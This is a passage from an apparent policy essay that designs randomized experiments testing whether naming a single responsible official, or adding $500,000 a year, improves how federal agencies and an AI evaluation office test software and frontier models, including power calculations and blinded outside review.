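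| | No extra money | Extra $500,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| A committee shares the duty | 20 agencies | 20 agencies |
| One named official has the duty | 20 agencies | 20 agencies |

The named official would have to be someone the agency already employs, with no more time for the work than the committee's members have combined. Otherwise the agencies with a named official would also have extra staff, and the study again couldn't separate the effect of naming an official from the effect of adding staff. All 80 agencies would get the same deadline, template and attention from the White House.

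After a year, outside testers who don't know which group an agency belongs to would repeat some of its tests and judge whether the work was adequate. Counting published reports would be cheaper, but the Energy Department's plan shows why a count alone isn't enough.

Researchers would estimate the effect of naming an official by comparing the 40 agencies that have one with the 40 that don't. Half of each group has extra money, so a difference between the groups couldn't be due to money. They would estimate the effect of extra money in the same way. With 40 agencies in each group, they could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 50% to 79% in the share doing adequate work.

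Naming one responsible official might help only when that official has money to spend. Detecting this would take about four times as many agencies as detecting an overall effect of the same size, and the federal government doesn't have that many.

Agencies that check their own software also aren't testing frontier models under pressure from developers and the White House. A smaller experiment inside the AI office would be closer to the real work. For each evaluation, the office could decide by lottery whether one evaluator or the whole team signs the technical report, and whether the team gets two extra people. The Director would include some models with known dangerous abilities and see which teams found those abilities. At 24 evaluations a year, the experiment would produce 72 results in about three years. It would show how signing affects an evaluator, who has much less to lose than a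 Director answering to Congress.
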